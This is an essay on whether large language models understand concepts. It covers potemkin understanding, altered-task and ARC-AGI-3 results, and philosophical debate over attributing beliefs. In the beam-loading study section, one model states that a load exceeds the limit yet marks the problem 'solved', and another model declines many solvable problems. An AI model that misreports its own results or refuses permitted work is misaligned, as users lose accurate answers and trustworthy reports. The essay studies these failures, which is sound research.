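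They state the argument formally. Let X be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible examples of it. An interpretation is a function f that gives each string in X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people could have, and F_l is the set that LLMs could have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which the following holds:

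If f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

So a person who gets the whole keystone right must have the correct interpretation. Suppose that a haiku is any three-line poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and that people misunderstand this in only three ways. The last row of the table adds a rule that no person would hold.

| Interpretation | Is a 5-8-5 poem about snow a haiku? | Is a 5-7-5 poem about trains? | Is a 5-7-5 poem about jazz? |
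|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | yes | yes |
| The middle line has eight syllables | yes | no | no |
| Any three short lines will do | yes | yes | yes |
| 5-7-5, and about nature | no | no | no |
| 5-7-5, without the letter z | no | yes | no |

Only together do the questions about snow and trains form a keystone for people, because anyone with one of the three human misunderstandings would get at least one of them wrong. But a machine that followed the rule about the letter z would answer both correctly and then reject the poem about jazz. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend. A system has it if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its interpretation isn't f*.

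"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" concludes that exams designed for people are valid tests of LLMs if LLMs can misunderstand a concept in only the same ways people can (F_l = F_h). The argument needs less than that, since an exam would also work if every way an LLM could misunderstand the concept led to at least one wrong answer. Researchers could therefore write different exams for LLMs if they knew how LLMs misunderstand concepts. But if LLMs can misunderstand a concept in too many ways, no short exam would catch them all.

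When a person passes an exam, we conclude that she can also use what she knows outside it. Mancoridis and colleagues question whether we can conclude the same about LLMs. Their argument doesn't affect the narrower statistical inference from a random sample of questions to others of the same kind.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

To test LLMs, they chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and used the definition of each concept as its keystone. The seven models, released in 2024 and early 2025, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They did much worse when they had to use a concept they had just defined correctly:

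| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 27% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it is, or isn't, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When asked to complete such a poem, it supplied "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it said they didn't.

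The rate for the first task is twice the share of wrong answers because a model could get half of the questions right by guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical blog post, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. Doubling is a reasonable way to correct for guessing but easy to misread, and the post itself halves all three rates although only the first was doubled.

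The critic's better objection is that the researchers tested no people. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply. For example, a student may know Newton's laws but expect a ball dropped by a runner to fall straight down. So a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the models made mistakes that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make, but they support this with selected examples. The critic also expects people to do better than the models did, though how much better is unknown.

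Some of the tasks may also have measured something other than understanding. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong about 9% of the time when classifying examples from game theory, where the answers are mathematical. It was wrong about 41% of the time on psychological biases, where it had to judge whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism", and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. The game theory writing tasks had extra requirements, such as a three-by-three table in which no number appears twice and a set number of outcomes is Pareto optimal (meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse). Someone could understand Pareto optimality and still fail a task like that. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all of their game theory writing tasks.

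Adding questions to the keystone, so that a model had to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept, helped only modestly. Models still often failed on further examples. However, the researchers credited a model with understanding only if it answered ten more questions correctly. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

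Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model which it was. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about 32% of the time, but two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so 2% of the time or less. On another test, in which models graded their own answers to questions they had written, the reasoning models were no better than the others. Mancoridis and colleagues treat the disagreements on that test as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But the grader had to reject any answer with a flaw, even a slip in arithmetic, so the test gives a lower bound on mistakes, not all of which are misunderstandings.

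So a correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it could use the concept. We can infer little about the models of late 2026 from these rates. The formal argument doesn't depend on the rates, and it applies to any system that might misunderstand things in ways people don't.

### Familiar tasks with a change

A researcher can look for unusual misunderstandings by changing one thing about a familiar task. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and other models of the time. One task was addition in base nine, where each column carries at nine, so 25 + 46 is 72 instead of 71. Anyone who understands why carrying works can adapt the method, but someone who has only practised it in base ten may not. The models did much worse on the changed tasks than on the originals, though often better than chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly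 on procedures specific to the familiar versions. Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base nine, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that someone lacks the general idea.

Researchers can also change a task by making it longer. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving it takes at least 31 moves with five discs and 1,023 with ten. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero, even when the researchers gave them the method. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began writing less reasoning, although they had room for more.

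Alex Lawsen replied that some of the solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked the models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, rather than list the moves, they did well. Accuracy can also fall steeply just because a solution is longer. A solver who gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 31 moves without a mistake about 97% of the time, but 1,023 moves only about 36% of the time, even though she understands the puzzle equally well in both cases.

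One of Apple's results is harder to explain by length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disc tower in 31 moves, but it failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the internet, so the model may have seen few of them. If so, it failed on a less familiar case. But 11 moves with more restrictions on each can also be harder than 31 that follow a simple pattern.

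A third approach is to ask a system what rule it is using. Melanie Mitchell's group did this in the 2025 paper *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, using puzzles that show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the highest shape. If the highest shape is also the largest in every example, a system using the rule "keep the largest shape" may give the right answer for the wrong reason, but it will fail on a grid where a smaller shape is highest.

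When the models received the grids as text, some matched people's accuracy. But the rules they stated relied on such shortcuts considerably more often than people's did, so their accuracy overstated how well they had grasped the intended ideas. When they received the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but it understated what they had grasped, because they often stated the intended rule and then applied it wrongly. Both conclusions assume that the models stated the rules they actually used, which LLMs don't always do when they explain themselves.

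### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to make familiarity less useful. It consists of simple games on a coloured grid with no instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal, and reach it. People who had never seen the games solved all 135 of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that no leading model scored above 1%.

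A score of 1% doesn't mean that a model solved 1% of the games. As The Decoder explains, the score for each level compares how many actions the model and a person took:

score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

The score can't exceed 100%. If the person solves a level in 10 actions and the model solves it in 100, the model scores 1% for that level. The formula is meant to penalise players who try everything until something works. At launch, the person in the formula was the second-best of ten first-time players. Someone who needed one and a half times as many actions as that player would score 44%.

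The scores rose quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score in March, at 0.37%, and an April revision of the foundation's paper put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead at 0.50%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* report the later scores.

| Model | Score in the standard set-up |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
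| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

In a different set-up, Astra scored 99.9%. It took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, though the median is a lower bar than the second-best of ten. ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact logical notation and used them to keep track of the game and plan. These notes are better evidence of an inner model than the score is, but to know how much Astra relied on them, someone would have to change them and see whether its moves changed.

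By September, LLMs could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, even if none could in March. But once a model scores close to the maximum on a test, that test can't show whether the next model is better. The high score also may not show that the model can do the same with games of a different kind. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the ones in the test. On a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common elements, before its first move, but it scored lower than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

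Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same kind, but his test can't show whether Anthropic trained Opus 5 that way. If it did, Opus 5 still learned something general, since it could play games it had never seen. People who solve many crosswords likewise get better at new ones without having memorised the answers, though this doesn't necessarily make them good at chess.

Changing the questions can alter the scores a great deal. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that when the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of models, made a large share of its tasks secret and deliberately ambiguous, the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent. The fall could mean that the models' developers had tuned them to the public questions, or that the new tasks measure a different ability. Chen and colleagues recommend narrowing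 a claim about understanding until it matches the evidence. ARC-AGI-3, for example, supports well the narrow claim that Astra can work out the rules of short grid games.

### Competence and performance

Astra's two scores come from the same model run in different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what it can carry over from one move to the next. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, with a compressed record of longer games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% when it lost its reasoning after every action and 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep that reasoning and summarised older parts of the game. With both changes, it solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard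 had got past the first, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they do with it on a particular occasion. A tired person may lose track of a long sentence, but she still knows the grammar. Similarly, a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would play these games badly, but we wouldn't infer that she couldn't work out the rules.

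A defender of LLMs could explain away almost any failure like this, so the distinction needs a test. One test is to remove the supposed obstacle without supplying the answer and see whether the mistakes stop. OpenAI's settings meet this condition because they contain no information about the games. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts such settings if they are available to every customer and weren't developed for the benchmark, but he rules out harnesses built to solve it. Researchers working with Duke University showed why by hand-building one for a single game. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the harness was supplying the competence rather than revealing it.

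Letter-counting is another case where removing an obstacle helped. LLMs process text as tokens, not letters, and people often cited LLMs' letter-counting mistakes as proof that they didn't understand words. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports results for six models on five such questions. They were right 80.3% of the time with reasoning off and 99.3% with it on. Two Claude models made no mistakes either way. The models could evidently count letters but overall made more mistakes when they had to answer at once, as people might if they had to answer without counting.

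The mistakes a model still makes when it can reason are more informative. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) gave reasoning models short stories that psychologists use to test whether people understand what others think and intend. The models made no mistakes on stories about lies, pretence, jokes, white lies or misunderstandings, but they made a few on stories about double bluff, where someone tells the truth expecting nobody to believe it. Three of the models considered a double bluff while reasoning about one story, then settled on a different explanation that also made some sense. They clearly had the concept but misjudged whether it applied.

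### Noticing that a problem has no answer

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, tested whether LLMs can calculate correctly yet fail to recognise when a problem has no answer. They asked 12 models about steel beams under load and turbine disks spinning at high speed. One question was how much bending would remain in a beam after it had been loaded and unloaded. In half of the problems, the load was more than the beam could bear. The beam would have collapsed, so the question had no answer and the model should have replied "cannot solve".

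Separately, they asked each model to calculate the limits themselves. Three of the models show how differently these abilities can combine:

| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Possible beams solved | Limits calculated precisely enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

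Opus 5.5 rejected all 70 impossible problems, as an engineer should, even when a disk or load was only 0.01% over the limit. It rejected none of the 70 possible ones. GPT-6-Luna's 19 rejections are much less impressive, because it also declined many problems that had answers, and a system that always replied "cannot solve" would get full marks on the impossible beams.

Opus 5's result is the strangest because it could calculate the limits and solved every beam problem that was possible, but accepted nearly all the impossible ones. In one reply, about a load 30% above the limit, it stated that the load was more than the beam could carry, but still gave a figure for the bending and marked the problem "solved".

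Two sections of different strength meet at the middle support, and the original problems did not make clear which section's limit applied. If the stronger section's limit applied, 14 of the 20 impossible beams would be possible. Yang and Wang rewrote the problems to make clear that the weaker section's limit applied and that the figures were exact. Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20, even though it stated in 13 of those replies that the load was impossible.

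Yang and Wang then gave the model 40 new impossible designs, mixed with 40 possible ones, and asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. It judged all 80 correctly. When they asked for a full answer about the same impossible designs, it accepted 21 of the 40. The model doesn't seem to say "solved" in order to give its other answers about the beam, which are still valid. When Yang and Wang asked for none of those other answers, it rejected fewer impossible beams, 14 out of 20 instead of 18.

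Opus 5 can therefore tell when a design is impossible, but often doesn't act on it unless someone asks. Asking "can the beam carry this load?" removes what looks like a gap between competence and performance, but it also tells the model what to check. The diagnostician who refers a patient she can't treat does so without being asked whether she can. On these beams, then, Opus 5 doesn't meet the criterion of recognising limits when it matters most, which is when the user hasn't noticed the problem either.

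A penalty for wrong answers can make a model more cautious. In one version of the test, a correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost nine, and "cannot solve" scored zero. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering scores p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9 points on average, which is above zero only when p is above 0.9. With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, and declined no possible ones. But Haiku 5.5, a smaller Claude model, declined 16 of the 20 possible beams. Most tests give no credit for declining, so training models to score well on them may teach the models to guess.

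To benefit from such a rule, a model has to be able to estimate how likely it is to be right. Forecasters call this calibration. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a system that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which answers to check.

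In early 2025, Humanity's Last Exam tested models on very hard questions written by specialists and asked them to state their confidence. The leading models got fewer than one in ten of the questions right but usually reported high confidence. The test makes models look worse calibrated than they are in general, because it includes only questions that leading models had got wrong. A person would also seem overconfident on an exam made up of questions that had fooled similar people. Still, a model that recognised these questions as unusually hard would have reported lower confidence, and these models mostly didn't. Users may not correct for this overconfidence, since research that Yang and Wang cite found that people overestimate the accuracy of answers that come with a model's usual explanations.

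### What people overrate

People also overrate their understanding. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. They gave themselves lower ratings after trying to write out, step by step, how a device works. They then answered a question that required a real grasp of the mechanism, and later read an expert's explanation, giving further ratings along the way. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overrating the illusion of explanatory depth.

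The effect was much weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, for procedures such as baking, and for the plots of films, so people aren't simply overconfident about everything. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that someone who can see a device's parts, or can work out how it works while looking at it, mistakes this for having the explanation in her head. People also rarely have to explain how a zip works, so they have little experience of failing at it.

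Trying to explain the device showed the participants what they were missing, and they changed their minds. In its replies about the beams, by contrast, Opus 5 wrote down why the problem had no answer and still marked it "solved". People can do something similar. Around 1980, French researchers asked schoolchildren a question like this: there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, how old is the captain? Most of the children combined the numbers to get an answer such as 36. They knew that sheep don't determine anyone's age, but they had learned that problems at school have answers. Training that rewards only answers could teach an LLM the same thing.

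The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against comparing animals or machines with an idealised picture of people, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation". Someone makes this mistake by treating a chimpanzee's or a machine's failure as proof that it lacks an ability without checking whether people would fail the same test. The mistake is easy to make when judging understanding, because people tend to remember the mechanic who can explain an unfamiliar engine and overlook people who can't explain how a zip works.

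His warning applies to the claim that no person would give the combination of answers that GPT-4o gave about the rhyme. That claim may well be true of "soft" and "out", but it is less obviously true of Pareto optimality. Only a test of people who had defined the concept correctly could show how often they misapply it. Yang and Wang didn't test any engineers or students either. Opus 5 accepts impossible beams far more often than Opus 5.5 does, but we don't know how Opus 5 compares with a student who has an hour to finish an exam and assumes that every question has an answer.

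A fair comparison can also count against a machine. The children who worked out the captain's age were seven or eight and had not studied ships, while Opus 5 had calculated the collapse load to well within one per cent. Even if everyone agreed that an engineer understood beams, she would probably lose her job if she calculated the load that accurately, wrote that the beam would collapse, and then approved it.

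## Whether functional criteria avoid attributing mental states

Yang and Wang found that Opus 5 sometimes wrote that a beam would collapse and then marked the problem "solved". They could report that these outputs conflict without saying that the model "knew" the load was too great or "ignored" it, which would attribute mental states to it. Chacón Sartori claims that none of his criteria require attributing mental states either.

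Early in his paper, Chacón Sartori says that calling an explanation "grounded" or "coherent" does not attribute inner experience to a system. Later he makes the much stronger claim that his assessment does not attribute mental states. A woman who believes that her keys are in the kitchen still believes it when she is asleep, so a criterion could imply nothing about experience and still imply that a system has beliefs.

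### The criteria without mental words

One way to test his stronger claim is to remove every mental word from the criteria and see what is left.

| Criterion | Version without mental words | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory structure | Changing one part of the system changes many of its outputs, just as changing the matching feature of the target would change the facts | The system sees why its answers are right |
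| Causal grounding | The system prints a text that predicts what a change would do, and the prediction comes true | The system believes the text |
| Recognising limits | The system prints "cannot solve" for most problems outside its range and for few inside it | The system knows that it is out of its depth |

Researchers could use all three versions, but very simple things pass them. If an engineer changes g in EQUATION, every answer changes in proportion. A good repair manual contains explanations that correctly predict what a repair will do. A pocket calculator shows an error message for 5 ÷ 0 but not for 5 ÷ 2.

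An engineer could combine the three in one box that contains EQUATION, prints the same correct paragraph about gravity with every answer, and replies "cannot solve" when someone enters a negative time. The box would pass all three tests for steel balls dropped from a modest height, but hardly anyone would think it had a mind.

The printed paragraph has no effect on the box's answers, so the box fails Chacón Sartori's further condition, basing. Basing can also be defined without mental words: if someone replaces the system's explanation with another, the system's next action changes to the one the new explanation supports. This version leaves out the idea that the system acts for a reason.

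These omissions limit what one can predict. When a pupil says that she can't add two fractions yet because their denominators differ, her teacher assumes she believes it, and so expects her to say the same to a friend, to rely on it in a test next week, and to be surprised if it turns out to be wrong. Someone who knows only that the pupil produced a true sentence has no basis for expecting any of this.

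### Understanding as a name for passing tests

A researcher could accept these losses and use "understands" as shorthand for passing certain tests. Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, does this for databases that software can reason over. On his definition, a machine understands a statement to the degree that it can:

- check it against its rules and what it already holds, and give a verdict with a reason
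- connect its terms to things it already has records of
- derive consequences from it, with a record of the method and the premises
- act on it, by running the computations that go with its terms
- delimit what it holds, by reporting its coverage and confidence and refusing questions that fall outside

Suppose a database contains the claim that a protein carries a certain sugar chain at position 62, and another source lists a different chain there. To check the claim, the machine has to determine whether the two sources describe the same conditions. If they do, they contradict each other, but if one describes a different tissue, both may be right. The machine might act on the claim by running a program that compares the two chains. If someone asks about a protein that its records don't cover, it should report that it has no record of it.

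Zappa doesn't claim that a machine that passes all five tests is intelligent in any wider sense. His definition also lets him make a refutable claim, that a system can't pass all five if its knowledge exists only as values fitted in training. He argues this is partly because such a system has nowhere to record what its knowledge covers. He says he would abandon the claim if such a system reliably passed.

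The definition is neutral about minds, but it can't show that these are the right tests. None of them checks whether an explanation predicts what an intervention would change. A database might hold the claim that storms tend to follow low barometer readings. It could check that claim, derive a forecast from it and report its own coverage, but have no information about what happens when someone pushes the barometer's needle down. Chacón Sartori would have good reason to deny that it understands storms. He and Zappa seem to disagree about which abilities matter for understanding, and choosing a definition doesn't settle that. If "understands" were only an abbreviation for a set of test results, they would be using one word for two different sets and would have nothing to disagree about.

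### The intentional stance

Chacón Sartori defends his use of words like "understanding" by appealing to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from its circuits, but it is far easier to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and won't give up its queen for nothing. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, and he thought it was justified whenever it predicts behaviour well. He also thought that evolution disposed people to take it readily. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, suggest that this is because missing a real agent may have harmed our ancestors more than imagining one. The ease with which people see a mind in a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that it has one, and taking the stance towards a chatbot is justified only if it predicts what the chatbot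 does.

Dennett's view sets a low bar for having beliefs, but it still attributes them. He holds that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that nothing further is needed to make them real. Anyone who relies on his argument is therefore saying that the system has beliefs in the same sense that Dennett thinks people do.

One could instead treat mental words as a useful pretence, a position that Millière and Buckner (2026) call fictionalist in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. This doesn't suit Chacón Sartori, because he says he applies "grounded" and "coherent" literally. And if "understands" were a pretence when applied to LLMs, his conclusion that they lack genuine understanding would be part of the pretence too.

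Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that the stance doesn't fit everything, since supposing that apples have beliefs and desires doesn't explain what apples do. They think it does help explain what LLMs do. For example, an LLM can make up a name for part of a picture it has just drawn with typed characters, and they find this easier to explain by the LLM's intentions than by the details of its computation. Interpretationists, who hold that beliefs are whatever best explains behaviour, should count this as direct evidence that LLMs have beliefs.

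Lederman and Mahowald add that the evidence should also influence anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true. Suppose someone gives it a 40% chance. Before considering the invented names, she thinks there is a 30% chance that LLMs have beliefs if interpretationism is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. The names raise the first figure to 80%. Her overall estimate then rises from 18% (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1) to 38% (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1), provided the names don't affect her other figures. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a person can be mostly sceptical and still have to take such evidence seriously.

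Evidence of this kind can also count against belief. Someone might assume that Opus 5 believes a beam will collapse and that it wants to report the truth. She will then predict that it replies "cannot solve", and she will often be wrong. She might do better by supposing that it wants to fill in every answer, or by giving up the intentional stance for this task. For an interpretationist, Chacón Sartori's results and Yang and Wang's therefore bear on whether these models have beliefs, because they are evidence about how well attributing beliefs predicts what the models do.

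### Functionalism

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays: what causes it, how it combines with other states and what behaviour it leads to. Similarly, a mousetrap is anything that catches mice, whatever it is made of. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a closely related definition by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. He defines desire in terms of belief in a matching way, so each definition depends on the other.

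Suppose a system that diagnoses engine faults orders a new fuel pump, installs it and stops testing the spark plugs. These actions would get the car running if the old pump were faulty. If the system counts as desiring to get the car running, then on Stalnaker's definition it believes that the old pump is faulty. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that LLM-based systems that plan and act can have both beliefs and desires on almost all the theories it considers. Theories that also require a disposition to have certain experiences, such as feeling surprised when the new pump doesn't help, would be harder for a machine to satisfy.

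For a functionalist, then, saying that a property is functional doesn't show that it isn't mental. Many functional properties aren't mental. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood but has no beliefs. A system that met only one of the criteria might have no more of a mind than a heart does. But a system that met all of them, including basing, would have states that respond to evidence, support correct predictions and guide what it does. That is close to the role functionalists give to belief, so the criteria are hardest to keep neutral about mental states when a system meets all of them.

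Chacón Sartori could reply that he hasn't said anything about beliefs. But if a chemist correctly reports that a glass contains H₂O, the glass contains water, even if she doesn't know that water is H₂O. Similarly, a researcher can describe a system's functional properties without endorsing functionalism, but her description may still have consequences for whether the system has mental states.

### Quasi-beliefs and real ones

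The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that it will rain if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it will rain. The term leaves open whether the system also has the real belief, and Chandaria and colleagues describe it as deliberately neutral. A doctor could say that an LLM quasi-believes a dose is too high, and use this to predict what it will recommend. She could speak of "quasi-understanding" in the same way.

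This form of neutrality is more careful than Chacón Sartori's, because the prefix marks what the speaker has left open. But it also leaves open whether the system understands. Interpretationists may also see no need for the prefix, since they hold that a rich enough pattern of quasi-beliefs simply is a set of beliefs.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) focuses on what researchers can find inside a system rather than on its behaviour. According to Millière and Buckner, he wants researchers to look for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble human beliefs and desires but need not share all their features. Looking for such states could be useful even to people who disagree about whether LLMs have minds.

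Beliefs also need a believer, and it isn't obvious what that would be with LLMs. As Chandaria and colleagues explain, Chalmers distinguishes the model from a "thread", which exists only within one conversation's memory and context, and from a "virtual instance", which can persist across conversations. He argues that users usually talk to a thread or a virtual instance, not the model. But a test score usually describes a model across many separate conversations. So when a model rejects 19 of 20 impossible beams, there may be no single believer that got 19 right.

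The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think this caution is unnecessary. When a user asks an LLM for the capital of Peru and it replies "Lima", people say that it answered the question, as they would of a person. Cappelen and Dever hold that such everyday judgments are reliable and literally true. They argue that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so whatever justifies saying that the LLM answered also justifies attributing those states to it.

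However, people also say that a calculator gave the wrong answer, without supposing that it intended anything. Cappelen and Dever could reply that an LLM does far more that resembles conversation, such as asking what the user meant. But if answering requires intentions, as their argument assumes, someone with good reason to doubt that LLMs have intentions can conclude that LLMs don't, strictly speaking, answer questions.

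In *Talking about large language models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan urged restraint in describing LLMs in mental terms. He pointed out that an LLM's basic task is to continue text. When someone asks who first walked on the Moon, the model in effect supplies the words likely to follow such a question in human writing. He accepted that people will say it "knows" the answer, as they might say of many devices, but warned that such words mislead more easily when a system talks as fluently as a person.

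Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that an LLM does nothing but predict text because it was trained to predict text. Training may have given it abilities that a description of the training leaves out, as happened with the network that learned to add on a circle. This weakens any argument that an LLM lacks beliefs because its basic task is to predict text. Shanahan's advice about words doesn't depend on that argument, though. A user who hears that a model "knows" a drug's side effects may expect it to mention them when they matter, as a pharmacist would, and Opus 5's replies about beams show that such an expectation can be wrong.

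### Representation, belief and experience

"Mental state" can mean at least three things here, and the criteria don't bear on all of them equally.

Representation is the least demanding functional criterion. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions for it on which many philosophers agree. A state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. The state must also be able to be wrong, which requires a standard for what it is supposed to track. Suppose a model reads "The key to the cabinets" and continues with "are" instead of "is". A researcher could check whether an internal state marks the subject as plural. If one does, and changing it to singular makes the model write "is", that is some evidence that the mistake came from a misrepresentation. This explanation does not require saying that the model believed there were several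 keys. Similarly, people's visual systems represent edges and shadows without the person having any beliefs about them.

Belief requires more than representation. In 2024, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for an internal state of an LLM to count as belief-like. It should mostly track the truth, it should be consistent with the model's other such states, researchers should be able to read it the same way whatever the subject, and the model should use it. Existing methods didn't meet this standard. When they tested probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones, the probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes may have learned to detect something like simple positive sentences of the kind found on Wikipedia. This result counts against the probes but leaves open whether the models had beliefs. Simon Goldstein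 and Levinstein also doubt that LLMs have stable beliefs, even if they have representations, because their answers change so much with the wording of a question.

Conscious experience is a separate question. Chandaria and colleagues built a model for estimating the chance that a system can be conscious, in which the user decides how much weight to give different theories. For current LLMs, the estimates ranged from below 1% to about 80%, depending on those weights and on how the user read the evidence. Chandaria and colleagues stress that this range shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions, and that it isn't a measured range. Chacón Sartori's criteria concern behaviour and, at most, computation. Some theories tie consciousness to a system's finer causal structure or to a living body, and on those theories a perfect score on the criteria would show very little about whether the system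 is conscious.

The table shows what one would have to attribute to a system that met each condition.

| Condition | Representation | Belief | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory structure | Yes, if the system uses the structure and it can be wrong | Not from this alone | No |
| Causal grounding | Not if the condition is only about the text | Only if the text states what the system believes | No |
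| Basing | Yes, if what the explanation states guides the action | Only if acting for a reason requires belief | No |
| Recognising limits | Yes, if the system tracks what it covers | Only if "recognising" means knowing | No |

Someone who agrees with Bourget that grasping is a kind of experience would change the last column, but only by adding grasping to the criteria. So Chacón Sartori's weaker claim, about inner experience, is sound.

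Many users don't separate the three, however. In a survey that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, 67% of American adults attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT, and those who used it more attributed more. Chandaria and colleagues worry that people who think a system is conscious may also treat it as a moral patient, something whose interests count for their own sake. If those people are wrong, they may divert resources and protections from people and animals. Chandaria and colleagues also worry that if a system is conscious and nobody notices, it may suffer without protection. They link moral status to consciousness, so passing a test of understanding gives no direct reason to treat a system as a moral patient.

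### The dilemma

The case for neutrality comes under most strain when someone wants the criteria to show that a system understands. These three claims can't all be true of a system that meets the criteria:

- Anything that meets the criteria understands its target.
- Anything that understands has a mental state, such as a belief or a grasp of why something is so.
- Nothing about a system's mental states follows from its meeting the criteria.

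The views differ over which claim to reject. Searle denies that meeting the criteria is enough for understanding. Zappa defines understanding in terms of passing tests, so understanding in this sense need not involve a mental state. Functionalists and Dennett would say that a system that fully meets good criteria does have mental states. Using Chalmers's vocabulary, a speaker can say that a system "quasi-understands" without choosing among these answers.

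If Chacón Sartori's criteria are weak enough to be neutral about mental states, the box with the paragraph about gravity meets nearly all of them, so meeting them doesn't seem to establish understanding. Strengthening the criteria to exclude the box may require him to bring in beliefs or reasons.

Requiring representation partly avoids attributing mental states. Freeborn's account excludes LOOK-UP by requiring that the system use a model to derive its answers, but it does not require that the system believe them. If the engine system meets his conditions, we can say it understands engines in this limited sense and leave open whether it has beliefs or experiences. Whether representation itself counts as mental then matters less, since anyone who attributes it can say exactly what they mean by it and how they tested for it.

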